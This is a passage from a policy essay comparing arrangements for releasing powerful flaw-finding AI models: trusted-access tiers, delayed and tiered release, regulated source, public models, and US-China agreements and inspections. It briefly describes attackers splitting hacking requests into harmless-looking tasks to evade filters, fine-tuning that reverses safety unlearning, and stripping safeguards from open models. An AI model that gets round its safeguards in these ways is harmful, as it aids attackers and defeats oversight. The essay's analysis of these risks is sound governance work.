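The tiers change what the model will do. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports Anthropic's own tests on multi-stage attacks. The filters on the public version stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. These tests don't show how well the filters handle disguised requests, like those of the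 Chinese group that split its attack into harmless-looking tasks in 2025.

Anthropic decides who gets access. It publishes its criteria, so applicants know what evidence to send, whereas the American government has not published criteria for its review of frontier models. But a refused applicant's only recourse is to apply to Anthropic again after seven days. The company may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies, and the terms offer no independent appeal against that judgment. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government, so a Brazilian bank that wanted to test its payment system in this tier would be giving American officials a say in whether it could.

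Anthropic also sets the line between the public and restricted versions. In August it changed Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring subjects such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the version before it. Both changes helped people who had been blocked from asking harmless questions. But outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's own assurance that the looser filters are as strong as the old ones.

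The arrangement can also give the gatekeeper a commercial advantage. An approved security company may use Claude on its own systems, but it needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. But it sells its own scanning product, Claude Security, through which business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the program, Pogorelec reports. Anthropic has a good safety reason to control resale, since it hasn't checked a reseller's customers, but this means a company that sells a competing scanner has to ask Anthropic for permission.

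Applicants also give up some privacy. An individual has to show a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic keeps most users' data to look for misuse. A bank's security team can easily accept this. It is more dangerous for a researcher who looks for government spyware on activists' phones, because a government could demand the records, which would identify the researcher and describe the work.

### Publishing after a delay

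A developer can also restrict access to a model at first and publish its weights later. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and gave it first to trusted partners. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

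Z.ai had reason to be careful. According to company figures in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5. On a test of exploiting flaws, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 but stayed behind the best closed models. Z.ai admitted that these abilities had developed faster than it expected. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, working with Chinese universities and security companies, confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Windows, Android and macOS.

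Two weeks is very little time to repair so much software. Under Commey's formula, a bank with half a year of early access has about a 60% chance of having its defenses ready in time, and a slower hospital has about an 18% chance. With two weeks, the same assumptions give 9% and 2%. A delay this short mainly gives the developer a last chance to learn about the model before releasing it.

The choice of partners matters as much as the length of the delay. Z.ai's partners learned of unrepaired flaws in software that much of the world uses. Beijing could legally have demanded the list of flaws, though there is no evidence that it did. An American developer's partners might face a similar request from Washington.

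A longer delay protects more defenders, and it still has an advantage over permanent closure because the gatekeeper's power over each model eventually ends. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, launched its Grok 2 model in August 2024 and published the weights a year later. If customers could count on such a schedule, those who lost access would fall only about a year behind, but they usually can't. Only reputation and commercial interest held Z.ai to its plan, and Meta has shown how quickly a company can change its policy on open weights. A developer could make its promise firmer by giving a copy of the model to a trustee with orders to publish it on a fixed date. The trustee would have to publish even if the model turned out to be much more dangerous than anyone had expected, unless someone could stop the release, and that person would be a new gatekeeper.

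### Tiered release

Z.ai set its own rules for GLM-5.3, as most developers do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that release decisions rest "solely on the judgment of their developers". In 2025, OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss model and trained a version to perform malicious tasks as a test. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available, and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, and OpenAI's caution could not protect anyone from those models.

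The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes common standards under which most models would stay open. Government safety institutes would define the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might have to present a safety case, a structured argument that links evidence to a precise claim about why the model is safe enough to release.

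For models that exceed a threshold but could still be useful to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest two kinds of restricted access. Researchers could apply for approval to download the weights, much as they now apply for sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. For those models, tiered release becomes closed control with a government institute supervising the developer.

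The download tier is also fragile. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. After that, people Meta turned down could get the weights anyway. A sandbox avoids this problem because the weights never leave it, though whoever runs the sandbox can shut people out.

### How a developer might set the thresholds

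A tiered system needs a way to assign models to tiers. The most detailed attempt is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai and published in November 2026. It has six stages, in which a developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the result, reduces the risks and governs any that remain.

The threshold depends on four things: where and how people will run the model (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source), what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards (the enabling capability), and how well society can withstand the harm (societal resilience). A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace societal resilience. A model too dangerous to publish today might therefore become acceptable in two years if hospitals had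 much better security by then. Open models reach the threshold at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because more people can misuse them and nobody can monitor them all.

The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model and must suspend the release of a red one. A yellow model calls for something in between, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. But the usual tools for managing a yellow model, such as user checks and monitoring, work only while the developer controls access to it. A yellow model therefore mostly stays closed until it moves to green. The framework's example is GLM-5.3, which was tested by vetted partners first and had its weights released last.

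A middle ground between open and closed models would be possible if safeguards kept working after a model's weights were published. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Models trained this way resist later tampering far better than models that developers patch after training, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing material in a prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering also probably suits biology better than hacking, because finding software flaws depends largely on general programming skill, which developers want to keep. Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model has worked less well. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

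The framework is voluntary, so no outside body can overrule a developer that puts its own model in the green zone. It also counts the harms of release more carefully than the harms of delay. It includes the spread of power among the benefits of openness, but none of the four factors measures what a developer or its government could do with a model that stays closed. A developer could keep a model in the yellow zone for years without having to estimate that harm.

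### Regulated source

Under "regulated source", the middle course from the 2023 forum essay, a public body would set standards for organisations that work on advanced AI. Any organisation that met them would gain access to what the others had built, and members could be required to share their code and other technical knowledge, presumably including weights. This was meant to slow the race between developers, since a company has less reason to cut corners for a lead that it will have to give away. The essay compared the regulator to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but can't order companies to share their technology.

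A reader of the essay objected that regulated source is not a midpoint between open and closed development. Under closed development, anyone may write their own code and decide who sees it, while regulated source would require them to get the regulator's permission first. The reader expected this to put AI in even fewer hands than closed development does.

The essay's author replied that members would share with one another, so the technology would spread more widely among competent organisations than it does now. The author accepted that the scheme would fail if only a few companies could meet its standards, and wanted the regulator to help new organisations qualify. Representatives of governments, universities and civil society would monitor one another within the regulator, and organisations could challenge its decisions in international courts.

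The objection is right that regulated source would restrict who may build models, but the reply is right that members would share access to what they build. Suppose five companies each keep one frontier model to themselves. If regulated source had thirty members, each could use all five models, so no company could exploit an exclusive lead over the others. But an organisation outside the scheme would be worse off than a start-up is today, because it could not lawfully build a competing model. Whether the scheme spreads or concentrates power therefore depends on the entry standard, and the large companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for one that is expensive to meet.

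Sharing also makes leaks more likely. Suppose that each organisation holding a model independently has a 2% chance per year of leaking the weights. With thirty holders, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Another reader predicted that regulated source would end up as open source for this reason, citing the LLaMA leak. The author answered that organisations can generally keep important digital keys secret, and that closed developers can suffer leaks too. Both points are true, but a closed developer has to secure only its own copy.

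The proposal is also vague about funding. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model and then has to share it will struggle to earn the money back. The author wanted to reduce the role of profit, which drives the race, but then governments would most likely have to pay for the training. That strengthens another critic's complaint that the scheme amounts to nationalisation. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* proposes a narrower and cheaper duty, under which states would publish their methods for keeping AI under control but not their methods for making it more powerful.

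### Public-interest institutions

Asawa and Gonzalez focus on what restrains whoever makes the decisions. They want non-profit institutions that do their own work at the frontier, train people who can advise governments, and share knowledge without necessarily publishing weights. They cite nuclear weapons as an example, since governments kept the designs secret but independent scientists understood the science well enough to warn the public and challenge official policy.

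These institutions would also need a secure way to examine the inside of closed models. Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective suggested that outsiders can do much more with this kind of access than with a chat window. Developers now control researchers' access, and Asawa and Gonzalez want proper governance standards for it so that an inspector who finds something embarrassing doesn't lose access.

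An institution like this might discover secret limits like those Anthropic put into Fable. It could not restore a customer's access or stop a government from using a model for surveillance, but it could help courts and journalists understand what had happened. It would also depend on its funders. Asawa and Gonzalez propose permanent support from governments, companies and philanthropists, because today's leading laboratories began with similar public aims and changed when they needed more money. Having several funders would make it harder for any one to control the research, but frontier research costs so much that the largest funder would probably still have a lot of influence.

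### Publicly funded models

A public body could also train a model itself, as happened in Switzerland with Apertus, the national model that Mozilla singled out for its openness. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Anyone can download it and study the training data, and no company profits from its users' dependence. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as Muse Spark Open, and was well behind the frontier when it came out.

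Switzerland therefore never had to decide whether to publish a model that could hack into banks. A public laboratory that built one would face the same choice as Anthropic or Z.ai. It could publish the weights, which criminals could then use, or keep them, which would give the state direct control of the model, with no company to refuse its requests or take it to court.

Public money is more useful against corporate abuse. A public model could remain available even if it made no money and the companies behind today's best open models stopped publishing. A model a year or two behind the frontier would still give businesses an alternative if a closed developer cut them off.

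### One flaw-finding model under three arrangements

Suppose a developer builds a model as good at finding flaws as Mythos 5.2, which rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws in a test Anthropic ran. A regional hospital wants to use it to protect patients' records, and a start-up wants to use it to sell security scans. A ransomware gang also wants it, and so does a police service that hopes to break into journalists' phones.

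**Trusted access.** Under rules like Anthropic's, the hospital can apply for the lowest tier and may have an answer within days, if its security is good enough. The start-up can apply too, but it needs further approval from a possible competitor before it sells anything. The gang would have to steal an approved account or pose as a testing company, and the developer might notice what it was doing. The police service could apply as a government testing team and lie about its targets. The developer might notice this too, unless the government had negotiated a private version that the developer could not monitor, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov.

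The hospital also needs other people to act on what the model finds. Between April and July 2026, partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first trusted access scheme for Mythos, found at least 129,000 verified flaws and rated more than 33,000 of them critical or high severity. Todd contrasts this with a different set of 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 were marked as fixed. The real number of repairs may be higher, but Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. It now offers free scans to open-source projects, whose volunteers often have little time for repairs.

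A gatekeeper can control access to a model's findings as well as to the model itself. Glasswing's original terms reportedly stopped partners from telling outsiders about the flaws they found, which left smaller companies without timely warnings. Tech Jack Solutions, citing Computing UK, says Anthropic later relaxed this rule.

A developer could give a model only to chosen partners for six months and then publish its weights. After publication, a hospital could run the model without sending data to anyone, and a start-up could build whatever it likes with it. Criminal gangs and police services would also get the model that day, and no developer would have a record of what they do with it.

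The damage depends on how many flaws people have fixed by then. Suppose the partners found 129,000 flaws and the software's owners fixed half of them. If the model rediscovered the rest at the rate in Anthropic's test, its new users could find about 58,000 of them. Most would be of little use to criminals. A September analysis that Todd cites found that attackers had exploited only two of 300 flaws discovered by Anthropic or its Glasswing partners. At that rate, criminals would exploit nearly 400 of the 58,000. The true number would probably be higher, because the rate comes from a period when few criminals had such a good model.

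These figures suggest that a model's release should depend more on repairs than on a set date. A developer could release the model once the makers of the most important software had fixed most of the flaws it found. A slow software company could then hold up the release, so the rule would also need a final deadline.

Under **regulated source**, thirty approved organisations hold the weights. The hospital isn't one of them, but it can buy scans from any of the thirty, so a single refusal does little harm. The start-up can also buy from them, or try to qualify as a member. The gang has to wait for a leak, which on the earlier assumption has a 45% chance of happening within a year.

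The police service would look for the member least likely to question its requests. If a state laboratory belonged to the scheme, the police might get help without any company seeing the request. The regulator could expel the laboratory for this, but could not be sure that the laboratory had deleted its copy of the model.

### Which harms shrink and which move

| Arrangement | Who decides on access? | Who can copy the weights? | Who can withdraw access? | What restrains the decider? |
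|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Developer, sometimes with its government | Developer | Developer or its government | Competition, reputation and courts |
| Delayed release | Developer, until publication | Everyone, after the delay | Nobody, after the delay | The promise to publish |
| Tiered release | Developer, within limits set by safety institutes | Everyone or approved researchers, depending on the tier | Only the operator of a sandbox | Shared public standards |
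| Concordia and Z.ai's framework | Developer | Everyone, if the model is green | Developer, until publication | Its own rules |
| Regulated source | Regulator | Approved members | Regulator, but members may keep copies | A mixed board and courts |
| Public-interest institutions | Developer, under outside rules for researchers | Developer | Developer, under the same rules | Informed outsiders |
| Publicly funded open model | Public body, once | Everyone | Nobody | Voters and funders |

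Trusted access reduces crime and misuse by hostile states, but it doesn't protect customers from abuse by the developer. In the highest tier, it also gives the developer's government a say in who gets access. Delayed release limits how long a company can abuse its control of a particular model, but it only postpones misuse by criminals.

Tiered release would make careless publication rarer and move some of the developer's power to government safety institutes. The framework also guards against carelessness, but it creates no new gatekeeper because the developer judges itself. Regulated source would reduce corporate abuse among its members, but it would create the most powerful new gatekeeper and make leaks more likely.

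Public-interest institutions would make abuse harder to hide and leave the decision with the developer, though their funders would gain some influence. A public open model protects customers who can manage with a model behind the frontier. It becomes dangerous only if it gets good enough to be worth misusing, and the state that paid for it then decides what to do.

Most middle courses therefore keep at least one of the two harms, but that is a weak reason to choose an extreme. For example, giving trusted users access to a model before publishing it leaves some of both harms, but it also gives defenders time to prepare and customers a date when their dependence ends. Political misuse by states is the hardest harm to reduce this way, because safety institutes, regulators and public laboratories all take power from companies, and most of them would give it to a government.

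## Could rival states and companies keep to a common arrangement?

Trusted access, delayed release and regulated source all require somebody to hold a model back, and they work only while nobody else publishes an equally capable one. A developer controls only its own weights, and a government can give orders only to developers within its reach. The best open models come from China and the best closed ones from the United States, so a rule about publication would have to hold between companies that compete for customers and between governments that regard each other as military rivals.

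### One holdout is enough

Suppose ten developers each have a model that can break into banks' computers, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it this year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. One publication would spread the capability nearly as widely as ten, because anyone can copy the files. To bring the overall chance down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its own chance of publishing to about 1%.

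In a 2016 paper, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It affects a group whose members all want the best outcome but can each act alone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Everyone's judgement contains some error, so the person who acts is usually the one who most overestimates the benefits. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong. The philosophers recommend that members defer to the group to some extent, for example by taking a vote.

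A vote can correct an honest mistake, but it won't make a company give up income. Z.ai publishes its models partly to win American customers, so it may publish even if it understands the risks. Developers also differ widely in how likely they are to publish. If one has an 80% chance of publishing and nine others have a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one publishes is 92%. A binding promise from the nine not to publish would lower this only to 80%. An agreement among most developers therefore does little to prevent publication if it leaves out the one most likely to publish.

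Anthropic's experience with Mythos shows how quickly a holdout can undo one company's restraint. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, an unnamed American developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that a user could strip out the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The American developer may have had reasons to make a Chinese competitor look dangerous, but AISI's later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro support its report. Anthropic's decision gave defenders a few extra months, but the company could not extend that time.

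Releasing a model can harm people in a country that had no part in the release. In late September and early October, someone hacked several of South Korea's largest banks. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A South Korean law against the model would hardly have stopped someone who was already willing to break the law.

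### A game between two states

A simple game shows when two governments could keep to a rule against publishing dangerous models. Each government either restricts publication or allows it, and invented scores represent how much each government values the result.

| | China restricts | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US restricts** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US releases** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

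If the United States expects China to restrict, it gets 3 by restricting and 2 by releasing. If it expects China to release, it gets 0 by restricting and 1 by releasing. China faces the same payoffs, so each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and mutual restriction and mutual release are both stable. If p is the chance that the rival restricts, restricting is worth 3p on average and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restricting is better when p is above one half. Two governments that each thought the other more likely than not to restrict could therefore keep to the rule without anyone to enforce it.

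If the score for releasing alone rises from 2 to 4, each state does better by releasing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival releases. Both therefore release and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both held back. Trust no longer helps, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets its highest score by breaking the rule.

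In this version of the game, a penalty could make restraint stable again if sanctions or lost customers took more than 1 point off a lone releaser's score, leaving it below 3. Repetition could also help. Suppose the states face the same choice every year, and each gives up on restraint for good once the other releases. If w is the weight a government gives to next year's score compared with this year's, keeping the rule for ever is worth 3 ÷ (1 − w), and breaking it is worth 4 + w ÷ (1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good when w is one third or more, and most governments give next year more weight than that. But a government might give it less if it thought the next generation of AI would settle the contest for good.

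### How well the game fits the United States and China

For today's models, China's reward for releasing alone looks closer to 4 than to 2. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. Cheung and Wang report that developers have built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national AI programme has also used. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that free models bring Chinese start-ups investors and talent, and put pressure on American companies' high prices. If the United States closed all its models, China would have this market almost to itself.

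The score of 0 for a lone restrictor fits the United States less well. American companies earn a great deal of money by keeping their strongest models closed while Chinese companies publish theirs. They lose little through restraint because they would mostly choose it anyway. The United States would lose influence in the market for open models, which Just Security expects China to take over if American companies withdraw. This is a good argument against banning all American open models, but a weaker one against safety rules for the few most capable ones. A Lawfare article calls it a fallacy that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't.

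If both sides promised to restrict publication, China would therefore give up something valuable, while the leading American developers would carry on much as before. China would probably want something in return, and it most obviously lacks chips.

The scores also depend on the danger. A government that allowed the release of a model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus would expose its own people, so releasing alone might be worth far less than 3. Hacking lies somewhere in between. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could one day turn Beijing against open release. He doubts that dissidents will, because officials are confident they can trace anyone who tries to mobilise people online. Cheung and Wang describe the scholar Huang Li's proposal to bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find system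 vulnerabilities. The proposal is not government policy, but it shows that a narrow rule has supporters in China.

Commercial interests could also weaken China's incentive to release models openly. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about income from selling access. If more Chinese companies take the managers' view, they may stop publishing their best models even without a treaty.

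### What Washington has tried

American proposals in 2026 mostly concerned where a model came from. Lawfare recounts talk in July of sanctions and of liability for hosting Chinese models, but no general ban had followed by October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not added any Chinese developer to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, though Z.ai was already on it.

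Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep the models of ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, out of the Defense Department. It also covers "derivative models", including those fine-tuned, merged or distilled from a restricted one. Neither was law when Zhou wrote. In November, Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that the House committees wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also recommended an American open-weight programme. A separate bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones,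 according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

These measures may protect government networks from hidden flaws and political bias, but they would do almost nothing about misuse by others, because criminals don't need a federal contract to use a model. Even a rule for agencies would be hard to enforce, since suppliers may not know which model their product contains.

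Cheung and Wang say that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Chinese legal scholars have noted that uploading a model to a public site counts as publishing it under American law. The US government could order an American site such as Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, but people could still download the files from Chinese sites. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

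The Constitution may limit rules for American developers as well. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the source code of encryption software was protected speech. Model weights are different because nobody can read a trillion numbers as an argument or a set of instructions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unsettled whether weights are protected speech and wants any licensing scheme to include speech protections in case courts decide they are.

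A Senate draft bill from September comes closest to a rule about danger. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If it covered open weights, officials could act before publication, the only time a block can work. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for this kind of coverage. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk. Chinese developers would remain outside the Senate bill's reach.

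### What Beijing has tried

China's government can stop its companies from publishing models, so Webster infers that it did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Cheung and Wang add that officials at those meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

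On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on forty technologies, 23 of them in AI. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), Xie and Huang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, sets out the commerce ministry's explanation. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited list also includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

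How the rules treat a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users.

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Online access through an interface, app or website | Exempt |
| Installation on a foreign customer's machines | Needs an export licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence |
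| Technology that is already public | Exempt |

The draft therefore does little to stop open release. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open source and that companies with automatic licences could in effect export as soon as they filed. But filing gives officials advance notice of what a company plans to publish, and the government could later make the licences harder to get. The exemption for online access favours the form of use that leaves foreigners most dependent on China. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model that is good at finding flaws would count as restricted flaw-finding technology, so nobody can say how the rules would treat a successor to GLM-5.3.

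Some of this took effect at once. Exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the public consultation on the draft, which closed on 15 November. As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of a final list.

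American proposals classify models mainly by nationality, while China's draft does so mainly by how they leave the country. Neither government has asked the other to accept a common test for which models are too dangerous to publish.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments have at least begun to talk. Before 2026 they had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. The talks followed Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where the two sides also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). China proposed the export controls the next month, and a trade specialist quoted by China Money Network expected that Washington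 might retaliate.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a stolen or published model were used to attack a power grid, officials could quickly tell their counterparts that they had not ordered the attack. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and by then the model's files have spread widely.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that the American treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this. Such a promise can still matter if both leaders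 keep it, but officials have very little to check.

The World AI Cooperation Organization has more members and a different purpose, which for now is to spread AI. Twenty-nine countries joined it as founders in Shanghai in July 2026. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank China set up a decade earlier, except that it mainly offers access to models instead of loans. China's draft export rules would ease the terms for cooperation among the organisation's members. Membership might eventually give China a reason to accept safety rules, since a Chinese model could harm other members.

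As publicly described, none of these steps limits which weights a company may publish, requires a test before release, provides for inspections, or restricts how a government uses AI on its own people.

### Amodei's three measures

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei proposed restricting China's supply of chips, stopping large-scale distillation and testing all sufficiently capable models.

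A large advantage of chip controls is that they don't need Beijing's consent. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. Cheung and Wang cite DeepSeek's founder, who said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If controls leave fewer companies able to reach the frontier, fewer can hold out against an arrangement. But the controls have not kept Chinese models more than several months behind, and they strengthen a reason for publishing them. A company without enough chips to both serve customers and train its next model can let customers run the old one themselves. The controls may therefore make Chinese models weaker while leading companies to release more of them openly.

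Action on distillation has made some progress. Zhou describes defences that Anthropic introduced in October 2026, which stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning and screened for accounts harvesting answers in bulk. Anthropic said the measures had cut the reasoning that people could extract by 90–99% and had led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. It also conceded that they reduced its income and could disrupt legitimate users. It asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to the least protected service. This is a milder form of the holdout problem, since a copier who has to use a weaker model learns less. Stopping distillation would also not affect a Chinese developer that no longer needed to copy.

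Mandatory testing is the only one of the three that deals directly with dangerous releases from any country. Amodei accepts that it would have to be global and that "even the CCP would need to be on board". He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too, and judging by the game, an agreement seems most likely to hold there. He adds that new training methods, including some researched by Anthropic and AE Studio, may make open models safer. If they do, a developer could publish most of a model's abilities and keep back only the dangerous ones, so China would give up less by restricting its releases.

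The measures are in some tension, since the first two are meant to weaken China and the third depends on its cooperation. This doesn't rule out an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties while Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But it makes a broad agreement harder, because access to chips is probably the best thing Washington can offer in exchange for restraint, and Amodei wants to withhold it.

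All three measures also leave the governments and companies that hold closed models largely free to use them as they like. Amodei wants models tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks, but a government could still use a model that passed every test to read its citizens' messages.

### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

People who want a global body for AI often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the essay on regulated source did. The agency's inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build any and to accept inspections, and could get help with nuclear power in return. An AI treaty might offer countries that train no frontier models a similar exchange, giving them access to good models if they accept common rules.

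Inspectors can count nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and removing that much from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, and the copy fits on a few hard drives and gives off no radiation. A country that steals plutonium still has to build a bomb, whereas anyone with enough compute can use stolen weights the same day.

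Chips are a better equivalent of plutonium than weights are. They are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could plausibly count the chips and watch the large data centres. But the comparison holds only for training, because running a finished model takes far less hardware.

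The agency's history also shows the limits of inspection. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a response, so a similar arrangement for AI would be weakest against the two states that matter most. Even so, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than many people feared in the 1960s, so an imperfect agency may still be worth having.

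### What inspectors could check

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify a limit on large training runs. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. An inspector would then check the records from a sample of chips against the developer's full account of the training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually use these methods to verify rules, but warned that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested under attack.

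Sampling works well for large breaches but poorly for small ones. Suppose a country has declared 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for forbidden training. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the misused chips. If the forbidden work needs only ten chips, the chance falls to about 26%. A frontier training run would be hard to hide among declared chips because it needs many thousands of them, but a police unit needs very few to run an existing model over the messages of a few hundred journalists. Neither figure applies to chips that the country never declared.

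Compliance with a rule that requires testing before release would be easier to check for open models than for closed ones. A testing institute could record a digital fingerprint of the files it examined, and anyone could later confirm that the released files matched. Foreign scientists could then repeat the tests. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether the version that customers use, or the one a ministry uses, is the version that passed.

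Each government could also test its own country's models against an agreed standard, so that neither had to hand an unreleased model to its rival. If one government dishonestly passed a model, the other would find out when it tested the published weights, but by then it would be too late to take them back.

### Visible breaches and hidden ones

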